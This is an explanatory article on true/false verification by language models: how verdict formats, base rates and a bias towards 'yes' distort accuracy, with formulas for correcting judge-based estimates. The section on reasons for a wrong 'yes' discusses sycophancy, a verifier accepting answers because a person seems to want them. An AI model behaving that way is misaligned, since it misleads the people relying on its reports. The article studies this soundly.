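# True/false verification of a proposed answer: what it measures and how a bias towards agreeing distorts it

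## What the format asks and how answers to it are described

True/false verification tests a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, by giving it a question and a proposed answer and asking whether the answer is right. The model, called a verifier in this role, returns a verdict of right, wrong or, in some versions, "unable to determine". Schools and survey researchers used the format long before language models existed, and some of the vocabulary for its errors comes from their work.

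### One question in four forms

For example, a cook shares 3 dozen eggs equally among 4 children. How many eggs does each child receive? The right answer is 9. A tester can put this problem to a model in four ways.

| Wording after the problem | What the model sees | What it must return | How the tester grades it | What blind guessing earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing further) | The problem alone | An answer of its own | Compare the reply with 9 | Close to 0% |
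| "Choose from the options: a) 8 b) 9 c) 12 d) 16" | The problem and four options, one of them right | One letter | Check for b | 25% |
| "Is the answer 12? True or False" | The problem and one proposed answer, which may be wrong | "True" or "False" | Check for "False" | 50% |
| "Is the answer 12? True, False or Unable to determine" | The same, with a third reply on offer | One of three replies | Check for "False", and decide what the third reply earns | 33% if guesses fall evenly on all three and the third earns nothing |

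The true/false wording follows a template from *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025). Song, Chakraborty and colleagues gave five models 600 problems as open questions, as multiple choice and as true/false items. They also tried a statement ("The answer of the question is 12") and an extra instruction to solve the problem first, because they had noticed models choosing a verdict before working out the answer. Such details can affect scores considerably. On arithmetic items with a correct proposed answer, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time, scored 75.67% when the prompt asked for "True or False" and 49.00% when it asked for "Yes or No". With the instruction to solve first, the gap nearly disappeared (80.33% and 80.00%).

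Flipping a coin scores 50% on average on true/false items, whatever the mix of right and wrong proposed answers, while a model that always answers "True" scores exactly the share of items whose proposed answer is right. Testers can make guessing much less successful by grading items in groups. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) presented each option of a multiple-choice question to a model separately and gave credit only if the model accepted the right option and rejected all the others. With four options, a coin flipper would get credit one time in sixteen.

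For the arithmetic items, Song and colleagues made each wrong proposed answer by drawing a random number with as many digits as the right one. A verifier can often reject such a number after a rough estimate, or even after a calculation that goes wrong. For example, a model that mistakenly works out 8 eggs per child will still correctly reject 12. Wrong answers from real attempts at the problem are likely to be harder to catch.

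In the fourth form, the score depends on how the tester treats the extra reply. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" to logic items that each had a definite true or false answer, so every "Unknown" counted as wrong. On other items "Unknown" can be correct, since it may mean either that the model doesn't know the answer or that the available facts don't settle it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) places a statement in its third class when the model's knowledge supports neither the statement nor its negation strongly enough.

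The effect of question format on scores is clearest when the problems stay the same. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) finds that, on identical problems, accuracy is 12 to 39 points lower when models have to compute the answer than when they pick an option. For the weakest models, that gap is an upper bound on the effect of the format.

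### Four outcomes and three rates

If the tester knows which proposed answers are right, every "yes" or "no" verdict falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented for a test with 200 proposed answers.

| | Verdict: "yes, right" | Verdict: "no, wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed answer is right | 108 true acceptances | 12 false rejections | 120 |
| Proposed answer is wrong | 48 false acceptances | 32 true rejections | 80 |
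| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

Many papers instead use the statistical names true positive, false negative, false positive and true negative, where "positive" means that the verifier accepted the answer. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define the term explicitly in *Verification Mirage* because they study questions about medical images, where a reader could easily take "positive" to mean that the patient has the disease.

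Three rates summarise the table:

- The true acceptance rate is the share of right proposed answers that the verifier accepts, here 108 of 120, or 90%.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong proposed answers that it accepts, here 48 of 80, or 60%.
- The base rate is the share of all proposed answers that are in fact right, here 120 of 200, or 60%.

The first two describe how the verifier behaves on this material. The base rate is a property of the test, and the tester often chooses it.

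Overall accuracy depends on all three. This verifier gives the correct verdict on 140 of 200 items, or 70%, but it accepts more than half of the wrong answers, and answering "yes" to every item would have scored 60%. If the base rate were 20% and the verifier's two acceptance rates stayed the same, its accuracy would drop to 50%, although it would be no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. An accuracy figure for this format is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. There are several formulas for correcting a score distorted by a bias towards "yes".

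The cells record whether the model accepts or rejects the proposed answer, which need not match whether it says "yes" or "no". *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) includes a grading prompt in which "yes" means that the response contains a factual mistake. With that prompt, a model that leans towards saying "yes" will reject too many responses.

### Where the format is in use

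Some benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare models, include true/false questions. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), a test on a project management method, models averaged about 87.5% on 32 true/false questions and 94.45% on 32 single-answer multiple-choice questions. The two sets contained different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

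Researchers also ask a model whether its own answer is true, and treat the probability it assigns to "True" as a measure of its confidence. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) does this with ten models, having each response judged in six languages. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) studies such self-checks as a signal for when a model should withhold its answer.

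Models also grade the work of other models, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". Chandak and colleagues had models including DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini mark free-form answers to difficult exam questions. Fact-checking systems judge a claim in smaller parts. In *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), one component splits a claim into true/false and open questions, and another answers them or replies "Can't answer".

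Finally, developers can use a verdict to guide a system, either as a reward in training or as feedback to an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps. Jin and colleagues built a five-turn agent loop in which the prompt for each new attempt included the verifier's verdict and explanation. A false acceptance in such a loop can lead the model to keep the wrong answer, as well as distorting the statistics.

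### Four reasons for a wrong "yes"

A verifier shows agreement bias when it wrongly accepts more answers than it wrongly rejects. The verifier in the 200-answer example does this, with 48 false acceptances and 12 false rejections. The term describes this pattern, not its cause, and there are at least four possible causes.

A verifier that cannot tell whether an answer is correct may guess. If it guesses evenly, it will accept half of the wrong answers it guesses on, and these errors are easy to miss because so many of its other guesses are right. Chandak and colleagues calculate that a grader that can judge 60% of responses and flips a coin on the other 40% will be right 80% of the time. Guessing evenly also produces false rejections at the same rate as false acceptances. If a test has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, such guessing alone therefore cannot explain why one kind of error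 is more common than the other.

Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content "acquiescence". The psychologist Douglas Jackson demonstrated it by giving the same people a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes and a second version with every statement turned into its opposite. The two sets of scores should have correlated negatively, but they correlated strongly and positively.

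Jin and colleagues ran a comparable check on Phi-4-Multimodal, a model that reads images as well as text. They took 255 cases in which the model had accepted a proposed answer and a different answer was available, then proposed the different answer instead. The model accepted both in 187 cases (73.3%). Where the two answers were a plain "yes" and a plain "no" to the same question, it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases. Because every case began with an acceptance, these figures do not describe the model's verdicts in general, but they do show it accepting answers that cannot both be right. Ignorance may well be part of the cause, since a bias towards agreeing has the most influence when the model does not know the answer and has to guess.

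Sycophancy is the narrower case in which the model agrees because it has some indication that a person holds the answer or wants it to be true. A tester can look for it by keeping the proposed answer fixed and changing only whose answer it is. Chandak and colleagues raise sycophancy as a possible explanation for why more than 80% of their strongest judges' errors were false acceptances, but their data are inconclusive. The judging prompt contains a question and a response and mentions no person who might be pleased or disappointed, so acquiescence fits the result at least as well. Their other explanation, that judges often accept a response on its surface without working through it, also fits at least as well as sycophancy.

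The last reason for accepting a wrong answer is that a verifier may solve the problem itself, make the same mistake that produced the proposed answer, and accept because the two agree. This involves no bias towards agreeing. Jin and colleagues tested for it by hiding the wrong answer and asking the same model the question again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. These false acceptances will still occur even if a tester removes all social pressure from the prompt and balances "yes" and "no" perfectly.

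### Judging without a reference and matching to one

In true/false verification, the model must decide whether a proposed answer is correct without seeing a reference answer. In a different task, the model receives the question, the proposed answer and a reference answer known to be correct, and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. The tasks look almost identical from outside because both end in a yes or a no, and people describe both as having a model grade answers.

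Chandak and colleagues use separate prompts for judging a response without a reference answer and for matching it to one. The judge must decide, "to the best of your knowledge", whether the response answers the question correctly. The matcher gets the reference and is told to check only for a match and that it need not assess correctness. They compared both kinds of grader with a rule-based checker on hard competition mathematics, using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 as a judge and 0.98 as a matcher. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 as a matcher.

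A matcher doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, so gaps in its knowledge matter much less and it has little chance to repeat the original error. Researchers therefore often use matching to establish which proposed answers are right before they test a verifier. Jin and colleagues labelled their items this way, and a human expert agreed with the labels on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

Matching needs a question with a single right answer that a model could reach without seeing options. Chandak and colleagues screened the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 126 passed. For some tasks, verifying the proposed answer directly works better than matching it to a reference. If the task is to give any network in which two given points lie a certain number of steps apart, a program can quickly measure the distance. Deciding whether the proposed network has the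 same structure as a reference network can be much harder, and a mismatch would not show that the proposal was wrong.

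## Why checking an answer differs from producing one

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. To solve x² − 30x + 221 = 0, a student has to apply the quadratic formula or look for two numbers that multiply to 221 and add up to 30. To check whether 13 is a solution, the student only has to substitute it for x and see that 169 − 390 + 221 = 0. Checking also saves a little work in the egg problem, where anyone who sees that 4 × 9 = 36 can confirm the proposed answer without dividing.

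Often, though, a proposed answer contains nothing to test. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. If a tester turns one of them into a true/false item, such as "His birthday is 15 June", a verifier has no equation to put the date into. It has to guess unless it already knows the birthday, in which case it could have answered the open question. Counting is similar. In ten trials, the same model counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Checking "2" requires going through the letters, which is also how one answers the original question.

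Chandak and colleagues compare producing and checking answers for an imaginary solver that never makes mistakes. If a question has exactly one right answer, a perfect producer is also a perfect checker, because it can produce the answer and compare. A perfect checker can find the answer too, but it may have to test candidates one at a time, which takes at most 365 checks for a birthday but far too many for a long password. When a question has many right answers, producing one can become easier than checking one. For example, anyone can draw two networks that differ in structure by giving them different numbers of links, but deciding whether two arbitrary networks differ can be very hard.

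Real models make mistakes at both tasks, so these relations don't settle which one a given model does better.

### From a generator to a yes/no classifier

Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem that links the two kinds of mistake. It concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. For each prompt, a base model assigns a probability to every possible response, and it generates text by drawing from those probabilities. The construction, called "Is-It-Valid", turns these same probabilities into yes/no judgments:

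1. Divide the plausible responses to each prompt into valid ones and errors. For a birthday in a fixed format, one date is valid and 364 are errors. The generative error rate is the probability that the model produces an error, averaged over prompts.
2. Build a test. Half of its items are prompts with responses drawn from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors. The other half are prompts with a randomly chosen error, every error being equally likely.
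3. Find the prompt with the fewest possible errors and call that number E. Count the model as judging a response "valid" if it gives that response a probability above 1/E, and as judging it "error" otherwise.
4. Work out the misclassification rate, the share of test items on which this judgment is wrong.

With G for the generative error rate and M for the misclassification rate, the theorem is

G ≥ 2M − V/E − δ

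Here V is the largest number of valid responses that any prompt has. The first correction, V/E, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The second, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. It is the absolute difference between how often the model generates responses to which it gives a probability above the 1/E threshold and how often those responses occur in the training text.

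The theorem holds for any base model, but it is informative only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training on text tends to make δ small. If a model generated above-threshold responses too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by a single factor and rescaling the rest would improve its fit to the training text. A model whose fit is already locally optimal cannot be improved this way.

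The factor of 2 arises because correct and wrong responses each make up half of the test. If the model accepts a wrong response (a false acceptance), it generates that response with a probability above 1/E. In the test, that response is one of at least E errors for its prompt, so its weight is at most half of 1/E, or 1/(2E). A false acceptance therefore contributes at least twice as much to the generative error rate as to the misclassification rate.

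Linking false rejections to generation errors takes one more step. Suppose that 20% of the training text consists of valid responses that the model rates below the threshold. They make up 10% of the test, and the model misclassifies all of them. If δ is zero, the model also generates below-threshold responses 20% of the time. Very few of these can be valid, because there are at most V valid responses per prompt and each has a probability of at most 1/E. So nearly 20% of everything the model generates must be errors.

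### A worked example

A hypothetical base model is asked about many people's birthdays, each equally often. It has learned 80% of them perfectly. For the other 20%, it has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates.

The threshold is 1/364. For the birthdays it has learned, the model accepts the right date and rejects every wrong one. For the others, each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so it rejects them all, including the right one. Its only mistakes on the test are these false rejections: a fifth of the valid half, so M is 10%. There is no miscalibration, since the responses above the threshold make up 80% of both the model's output and the training text. With V = 1, the theorem gives

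G ≥ 20% − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 19.7%

The true generative error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%, which is close to the bound. Kalai and colleagues use the theorem to estimate how often base models will get such arbitrary facts wrong. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to give a false birthday at least 20% of the time.

Changing what the model does with the unknown birthdays shows the effect of δ. Suppose it always replies "I don't know", and this counts as a valid response although the training text never contains it. The model then makes no errors. M is still 10%, because the right dates for those people still fall below the threshold, but δ rises to 20% and the bound drops just below zero. Now suppose the model instead puts all its probability on one wrong date per person. M is almost the same, δ is again 20% and the bound is again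 useless, but the model answers one question in five incorrectly. Further training can move a model away from calibration in either direction, and we can't use the theorem to determine which has happened.

The bound also gives no information when there are only two possible replies, since V/E is then 1. For questions with C choices and exactly one right answer, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound without the calibration term. For some threshold, G is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the misclassification rate. The factor is 1.5 for four choices and 1 for two. A model that has to reply "True" or "False" therefore errs at least as often as the classifier made from its probabilities, but not necessarily twice as often.

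### What the theorem leaves open about a prompted verdict

In the theorem's construction, the analyst assigns the label "yes" after comparing a probability with a threshold, without asking the model whether the answer is right. When a tester shows a model a proposed answer and asks "True or False?", the reply depends on the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" after a different prompt, and the theorem doesn't constrain those probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't show that models are twice as good at checking answers as at giving them.

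The test also picks its wrong answers at random from all possible errors, whereas the wrong answers a verifier checks in practice tend to be ones to which some model gave a high probability. The model that puts all its probability on one wrong date per person would accept only one in 364 of the wrong dates for those people, but it would accept every proposed answer if the tester used the model's own wrong answers instead. Prompted models often accept their own errors too.

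Finally, the inequality gives only a lower bound on generative errors. A calibrated base model with a high misclassification rate must make many generative errors, but one with a low rate may still make many.

### The know-or-guess model

To get from a true/false score to an estimate of how much a model knows, testers need some assumption about guessing. The simplest is the know-or-guess model: the test-taker either knows an item and gets it right, or knows nothing about it and has a 50% chance. If it knows a share k of the items, its expected score a is

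a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1

A score of 80% implies that the model knows 60% of the items and guessed correctly on half of the remaining 40%. A score of 90% implies that it knows 80%, and a score of 50% implies that it knows none. The formula also doubles any sampling error. On a test of 100 items, a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the estimate of 60% has a standard error of 8 points.

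A guesser has an even chance if it guesses evenly, or if half of the proposed answers are right. If neither holds, as when a model always answers "True" on a test made up mostly of right answers, the formula breaks down immediately. There are several other ways for it to fail, and they don't all push the estimate in the same direction:

- **Partial knowledge.** A model that can't solve a problem may still see that 12,000 eggs per child is absurd. It gets the item right without knowing the answer, and the formula overestimates what it knows.
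- **A cheap check.** A model may confirm that 13 solves an equation that it could not have solved. It really does know the verdict, but k no longer estimates how many answers it could produce.
- **A false belief.** A model convinced that each child gets 8 eggs will reject the right answer, 9, and also reject 12. Over the two items it scores 50%, just like a guesser. If the tester proposes 8 instead of 12, it scores 0%, although the model itself has not changed.
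- **A wrong verdict despite a right solution.** A model may work out the answer correctly and still reply "False" to it. The formula then underestimates what it knows.

### The same problems as open, multiple-choice and true/false items

Song and colleagues collected data that allow a direct comparison. Half of their 600 problems were school-level arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K dataset, and half were short stories from the bAbI dataset, in which the model has to combine three facts to answer a question. They added two irrelevant facts to each story to make it harder. In the true/false version, each model judged every problem twice, once with a right proposed answer and once with a wrong one. The multiple-choice version had five options, the last of which was always "Something else".

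The tests, run in late 2024, used models that are now well out of date, so the scores are useful for comparing formats but not as a guide to current ability. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the know-or-guess formula to the average of the two true/false scores. All figures are percentages.

| Model and problem set | Open answer | Multiple choice | True/false, right answer proposed | True/false, wrong answer proposed | Known share implied by true/false |
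|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 92.00 | 89.45 | 93.00 | 97.33 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 79.60 | 69.67 | 75.67 | 96.67 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, arithmetic | 75.33 | 66.67 | 73.67 | 86.33 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 7B, arithmetic | 58.67 | 54.33 | 98.33 | 10.00 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic | 48.00 | 11.67 | 47.67 | 37.00 | −15.3 |
| GPT-4o, stories | 82.33 | 79.00 | 67.67 | 97.00 | 64.7 |
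| GPT-3.5, stories | 52.67 | 30.00 | 16.33 | 92.67 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, stories | 53.67 | 59.00 | 77.33 | 88.00 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 7B, stories | 36.33 | 39.33 | 99.33 | 19.00 | 18.3 |

The paper has conflicting results for Llama 3.2 1B on the stories, so the table leaves that row out.

If the know-or-guess model were right, the last column would roughly match the open-answer column. It does for GPT-4o on arithmetic, at 90.3% and 92.00%. For Llama 3 8B, the formula underestimates arithmetic and overestimates stories. The model averages 80% on the arithmetic true/false items, which implies that it knows 60%, but it solves 75.33% of the same problems when it has to produce the answer. On the stories, the implied share is 65.3%, but the model answers only 53.67% correctly. Llama 3.2 1B scored below 50%, which gives an impossible negative known share. Its score may be that low partly because it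 failed to give a clear verdict, since the automatic grading looked for "True" or "False" in the reply.

Human graders also marked the reasoning in each reply, and their marks show two of the failures above. When shown right answers to the story questions, GPT-3.5 accepted only 16.33% of them, although its reasoning was completely correct in 48.67% of its replies. In many cases it must have reached the right answer and then rejected it. GPT-4o rejected 97.00% of the wrong answers to the story questions but reasoned correctly in only 68.33% of the replies, which is possible because a model can reject a wrong answer without finding the right one.

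The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. With no further training, GPT-3.5 accepted 67.00% of right answers on the stories when the proposed answer was put as a statement, up from 16.33% when it was put as a question. An instruction to solve the problem first reduced the gap between Gemma's two arithmetic scores from 88.33 points to 12.67, which suggests that Gemma had mostly been accepting answers without working them out. But the same instruction doesn't help every model, since it increased the gap for Llama 3.2 1B from 10.67 points to 34.67.

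Song and colleagues' scores for the basic question wording don't support one of their key findings, that models do better when "True" is the correct reply. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B all did better on wrong proposed answers in both sets of problems, though GPT-4o's difference on arithmetic was not statistically significant. Gemma did much better on right answers because it accepted nearly every answer.

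The multiple-choice items also test whether models can reject answers. In one version, every listed value was wrong, and the correct choice was "Something else". GPT-4o chose it on 97.67% of the arithmetic problems, but GPT-3.5 did so on only 16.67% and Gemma on 2.00%. The models often picked the option closest to the number they had calculated. So a model may be able to produce a right answer and still fail to reject a list of wrong ones.

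### Similar totals, different questions

Chandak and colleagues made a similar comparison with their option-by-option scoring, which gives credit only if every verdict on a question is correct. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored around 50% by this method and around 52% when it had to write its own answers. The true/false version might therefore seem a good substitute for the open one.

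The model's accuracy was close to 50% both when it solved the problems and when it judged the options, but the two methods often gave different results on the same question. Agreement between them, measured by Scott's π, was 0.43, which at these accuracies means that the model succeeded at both or failed at both on a little over 70% of the questions. On nearly 30%, it either solved the problem but misjudged at least one option, or judged every option correctly but couldn't solve the problem. The totals were similar because these two kinds of mismatch were about equally common.

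Ordinary multiple choice, where the model sees all the options together, did worse, with an agreement of 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model got the question right as multiple choice but wrong in its own words. Judges and matchers both agreed much better with the true results. They have the advantage of grading the answer that the model actually wrote. The multiple-choice and option-by-option methods don't use that answer, and other behaviour gives only indirect evidence of whether the model could have produced a correct one.

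One problem with multiple choice is that the options themselves contain clues to the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on TruthfulQA v2, a set of two-option questions about common misconceptions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of ten-option exam questions, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for random guessing. A model that sees one option at a time can't compare it with the others, but the option may still look like something a test-writer made up. These results don't measure how much that clue helps when an option is shown alone.

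Chandak and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the Qwen family. The models' scores for judging every option correctly were close to their scores for producing an answer, and the smaller models were worse at judging. They take this as evidence that accurate verification can be almost as hard as generation on popular benchmarks. However, the scoring is demanding, because a verifier that judged each of ten options correctly 95% of the time, independently, would get all ten right on only about 60% of the questions. Judging a single option may therefore still be considerably easier than producing an answer.

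### Whether models endorse their own answers

Early work showed that a model can reject an answer it has just given, so checking and producing do not draw on the same knowledge in the same way. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15 and then replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how common such contradictions were.

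Consistency can't be measured by counting how often a model accepts its own answers, because a model that always says "correct" would get a perfect score. For the arithmetic tasks, the model therefore wrote both a correct and an incorrect answer, and then judged them. It was consistent if it accepted the answer it had offered as correct or rejected the one it had offered as incorrect. For some other tasks, the model chose between two texts shown in random order. Random guessing would be consistent 50% of the time in both designs. On average, GPT-3.5 was consistent 79.1% of the time, GPT-4 75.8% and the smaller Alpaca-30B 59.9%.

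Consistency varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on trivia questions, where it chose between two answers. On two tasks that used true/false verdicts, it scored only 75.6% for plain arithmetic and 62.0% for a puzzle that required changing one number in an equation. An inconsistency doesn't always mean that the verdict was wrong, because a model may try to give a correct answer, make a mistake, and then rightly reject it. A model that endorses its own error also counts as consistent.

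In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues instead measured P(True), the probability that a model gives to "True" when it judges its own answer. On its own, this number was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, so it was little help in telling whether the answer was right. To improve the model's judgment, the researchers also tried showing it five answers that it had sampled for the same question. This seems sensible, since an answer that keeps coming up is more likely to be right than one that appears once, but it means that the model's judgment then rests partly on producing answers again.

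They also found that answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whatever the size of the model doing the sorting. This fits the general point that a verifier's score depends on where the mistakes came from as well as on how good the verifier is.

### Why a right answer can have a low probability

Some of the disagreement between generating and judging is not a fault. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both right, and a good verifier should accept both, but a generator will say "helium" far more often because people do. The same applies to "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". A generation probability depends on both how likely an answer is to be right and how common it is, which is another reason why the threshold in the Is-It-Valid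 construction can't replace a verdict. Birthdays in a fixed format avoid this problem because each person has only one right answer and one way to write it.

Rodriguez and colleagues derive a correction by imagining an ideally consistent agent. It may be unsure which answers are right, but it never offers one that it takes to be wrong, unless someone asks for a wrong answer. For such an agent,

odds of accepting an answer = (probability of giving it when asked for a right answer ÷ probability of giving it when asked for a wrong answer) × r

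The factor r compares how readily the agent picks this answer from those it considers wrong with how readily it picks it from those it considers right. If a common word is common in both situations, r is close to 1 and can be ignored. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent says "helium" 40% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.4% of the time when asked for something that isn't one. For "oganesson" the figures are 0.1% and 0.001%. The ratio is 100 in both cases, so with r = 1 the agent should accept either answer with a probability of about 99%, although it says "helium" 400 times as often as "oganesson".

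Nobody can observe r in a real model, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily test whether it is close to 1. They therefore tested whether the correction helped in practice. They took fixed sets of right and wrong responses and measured how often a model's generation score ranked a right response above a wrong one, where 50% is chance. For Gemma-2-9b-it on prompts with detailed instructions, the raw score did so 57.5% of the time. They then applied a version of the correction that needs less computation, subtracting the logarithm of the response's probability without any prompt. This raised the figure to 81.0% without any training, and the correlation between the model's generation scores and its verdicts rose from 0.16 to 0.44. On programming problems, with a larger Gemma model, the same version improved the ranking but lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22. The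 version that uses a prompt asking for a wrong answer raised the correlation slightly, to 0.39.

They then used the corrected scores and some labelled examples to train models to rank responses in the same order as the models' own verdicts did, a method they call FLORA. On the programming problems, the larger Gemma model's ranking accuracy rose from 72.9% to 94.2% and the correlation from 0.22 to 0.76. Its verdicts also became more accurate. FLORA didn't always beat simpler methods, though. For Qwen-3.5-9B on the same problems, ordinary training on labelled examples gave a ranking accuracy of 94.1%, against 88.9% for the better version of FLORA.

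Some models can judge responses better than their generation probabilities suggest, and training can transfer part of that ability. It is unclear how far this extends, because Rodriguez and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which judging worked better than generating, and the instruction-following test had only 20 prompts. They also scored existing responses and did not show that the answers a model would give first had improved.

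## How a leaning towards "yes" changes the score

A tester can calculate the effect of a leaning towards "yes" from the base rate b, the true acceptance rate t and the false acceptance rate f.

### The verifier's own accuracy

A verdict is correct when the verifier accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Right answers make up a share b of the test, and the verifier accepts a share t of them. Wrong answers make up the other 1 − b, and it rejects a share 1 − f of them. Therefore

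accuracy = b × t + (1 − b) × (1 − f)

Suppose that a verifier accepts 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, and that 92.5% of the proposed answers are right. These figures are close to what Jain, Ahmed and colleagues found in *Beyond Consensus* (2025) when models judged feedback on students' programs. With 4,000 proposed answers, the expected counts are:

| | Verdict: right | Verdict: wrong | Total |
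|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed answer is right | 3,552 | 148 | 3,700 |
| Proposed answer is wrong | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| Total | 3,777 | 223 | 4,000 |

The verifier is correct on 3,552 + 75 = 3,627 items, an accuracy of 90.7%. A model that always answered "yes" would do better, at 92.5%. The two differ only on the 223 answers the verifier rejects, and 148 of those answers are right. The verifier can beat the model that always answers "yes" only if most of its rejections are correct, which would require a base rate below 86.2%.

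The same formula can be rearranged to show the effect of the base rate:

accuracy = (1 − f) + b × (t + f − 1)

For this verifier, accuracy is 25% plus 71% of the base rate. If only half of the proposed answers are right, accuracy falls to 60.5%. The base rate matters because the verifier is much better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones. If it did both equally well, t + f would equal 1 and its accuracy would be the same at any base rate.

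### The quality it reports for the work

Often the tester isn't interested in the verifier at all. The aim is to find out how good some other system's work is, and the tester reports the share of it that the verifier accepts:

accepted share = b × t + (1 − b) × f = f + b × (t − f)

In the example, 92.5% of the answers are right, and the verifier accepts 94.4%. The acceptance rate overstates accuracy by only 1.9 points here, but the gap grows quickly as fewer answers are right.

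| Share of answers that are right | Verifier's accuracy | Accuracy of always saying "yes" | Share the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 90.7% | 92.5% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 60.5% | 50% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 39.2% | 20% | 79.2% |

A verifier that leans towards "yes" therefore looks accurate when most of the answers are right. When few are right, the share it accepts makes the work look much better than it is. If only 20% of the answers are right, measuring the verifier's accuracy would reveal the problem, but someone who saw only the accepted share would think that 79.2% were right.

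Real differences in quality also look smaller in the score. Because t − f is 0.21, a 10-point rise in the share of correct answers raises the accepted share by only 2.1 points, which is easy to miss when comparing two systems.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the accepted share overstates quality when the base rate is below a certain threshold and understates it above that threshold, because there are then enough right answers for false rejections to outnumber false acceptances. The threshold is f ÷ (f + 1 − t), or 94.9% for the example. For a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, it is 75%.

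### Correcting the reported quality

If the tester knows t and f, the true share of right answers can be recovered from the accepted share a. Starting from a = f + b × (t − f), subtract f from both sides and divide by t − f:

b = (a − f) ÷ (t − f)

In the example, this gives (94.425% − 75%) ÷ (96% − 75%) = 19.425 ÷ 21 = 92.5%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from imperfect test results. Testers of language models usually estimate t and f from a calibration set, a smaller collection of answers that people have labelled right or wrong.

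The correction divides by t − f, so it magnifies errors when that difference is small. With a difference of 0.21, an error of 1 point in the accepted share becomes an error of 4.8 points in the estimate. Errors in t also distort the estimate. If t were measured as 95% on the calibration set instead of 96%, the corrected figure would be 97.1%, and at 94% it would be an impossible 102.2%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model's judgments of whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. There, t is 87.1% and f is 3.2%, so an error of 1 point in the accepted share changes the estimate by only about 1.2 points.

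Lee and colleagues give an approximate formula for the uncertainty. If the verifier judges n answers, and the calibration set contains R right answers and W wrong ones,

standard error = √[a(1 − a)/n + b² × t(1 − t)/R + (1 − b)² × f(1 − f)/W] ÷ (t − f)

Suppose people label 200 answers drawn at random, of which 185 are right and 15 are wrong, and the verifier judges so many others that the first term is negligible. The standard error in the example is then about 7.5 points. It would be 1.5 points if f were 5% and 24 points if f were 90%. Using only the share of right answers among the 200 labelled ones gives a standard error of 1.9 points, so in the example the tester would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the verifier.

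The correction is more attractive when one calibration set can serve many systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this requires the judge's two rates to stay the same across systems. The paper also describes an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it by the difference between the accepted shares in the test and calibration sets. The adjustment is weighted to reduce uncertainty, so an uninformative verifier can receive very little weight. However, Lee and colleagues show that existing alternatives can be biased when the test and calibration sets have different distributions, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula still works if t and f are unchanged.

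If t equals f, the verifier accepts the same share of right and wrong answers, so the accepted share contains no information about the base rate and no correction can recover it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore requires the true positive rate to be higher than the false positive rate. For a verifier that accepts everything, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a practical example, in which an automated judge flagged no failures in a batch of work by transaction-handling agents. Without independent human labels, the judge's 0% failure rate put no limit on the true failure rate.

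### Sensitivity and criterion
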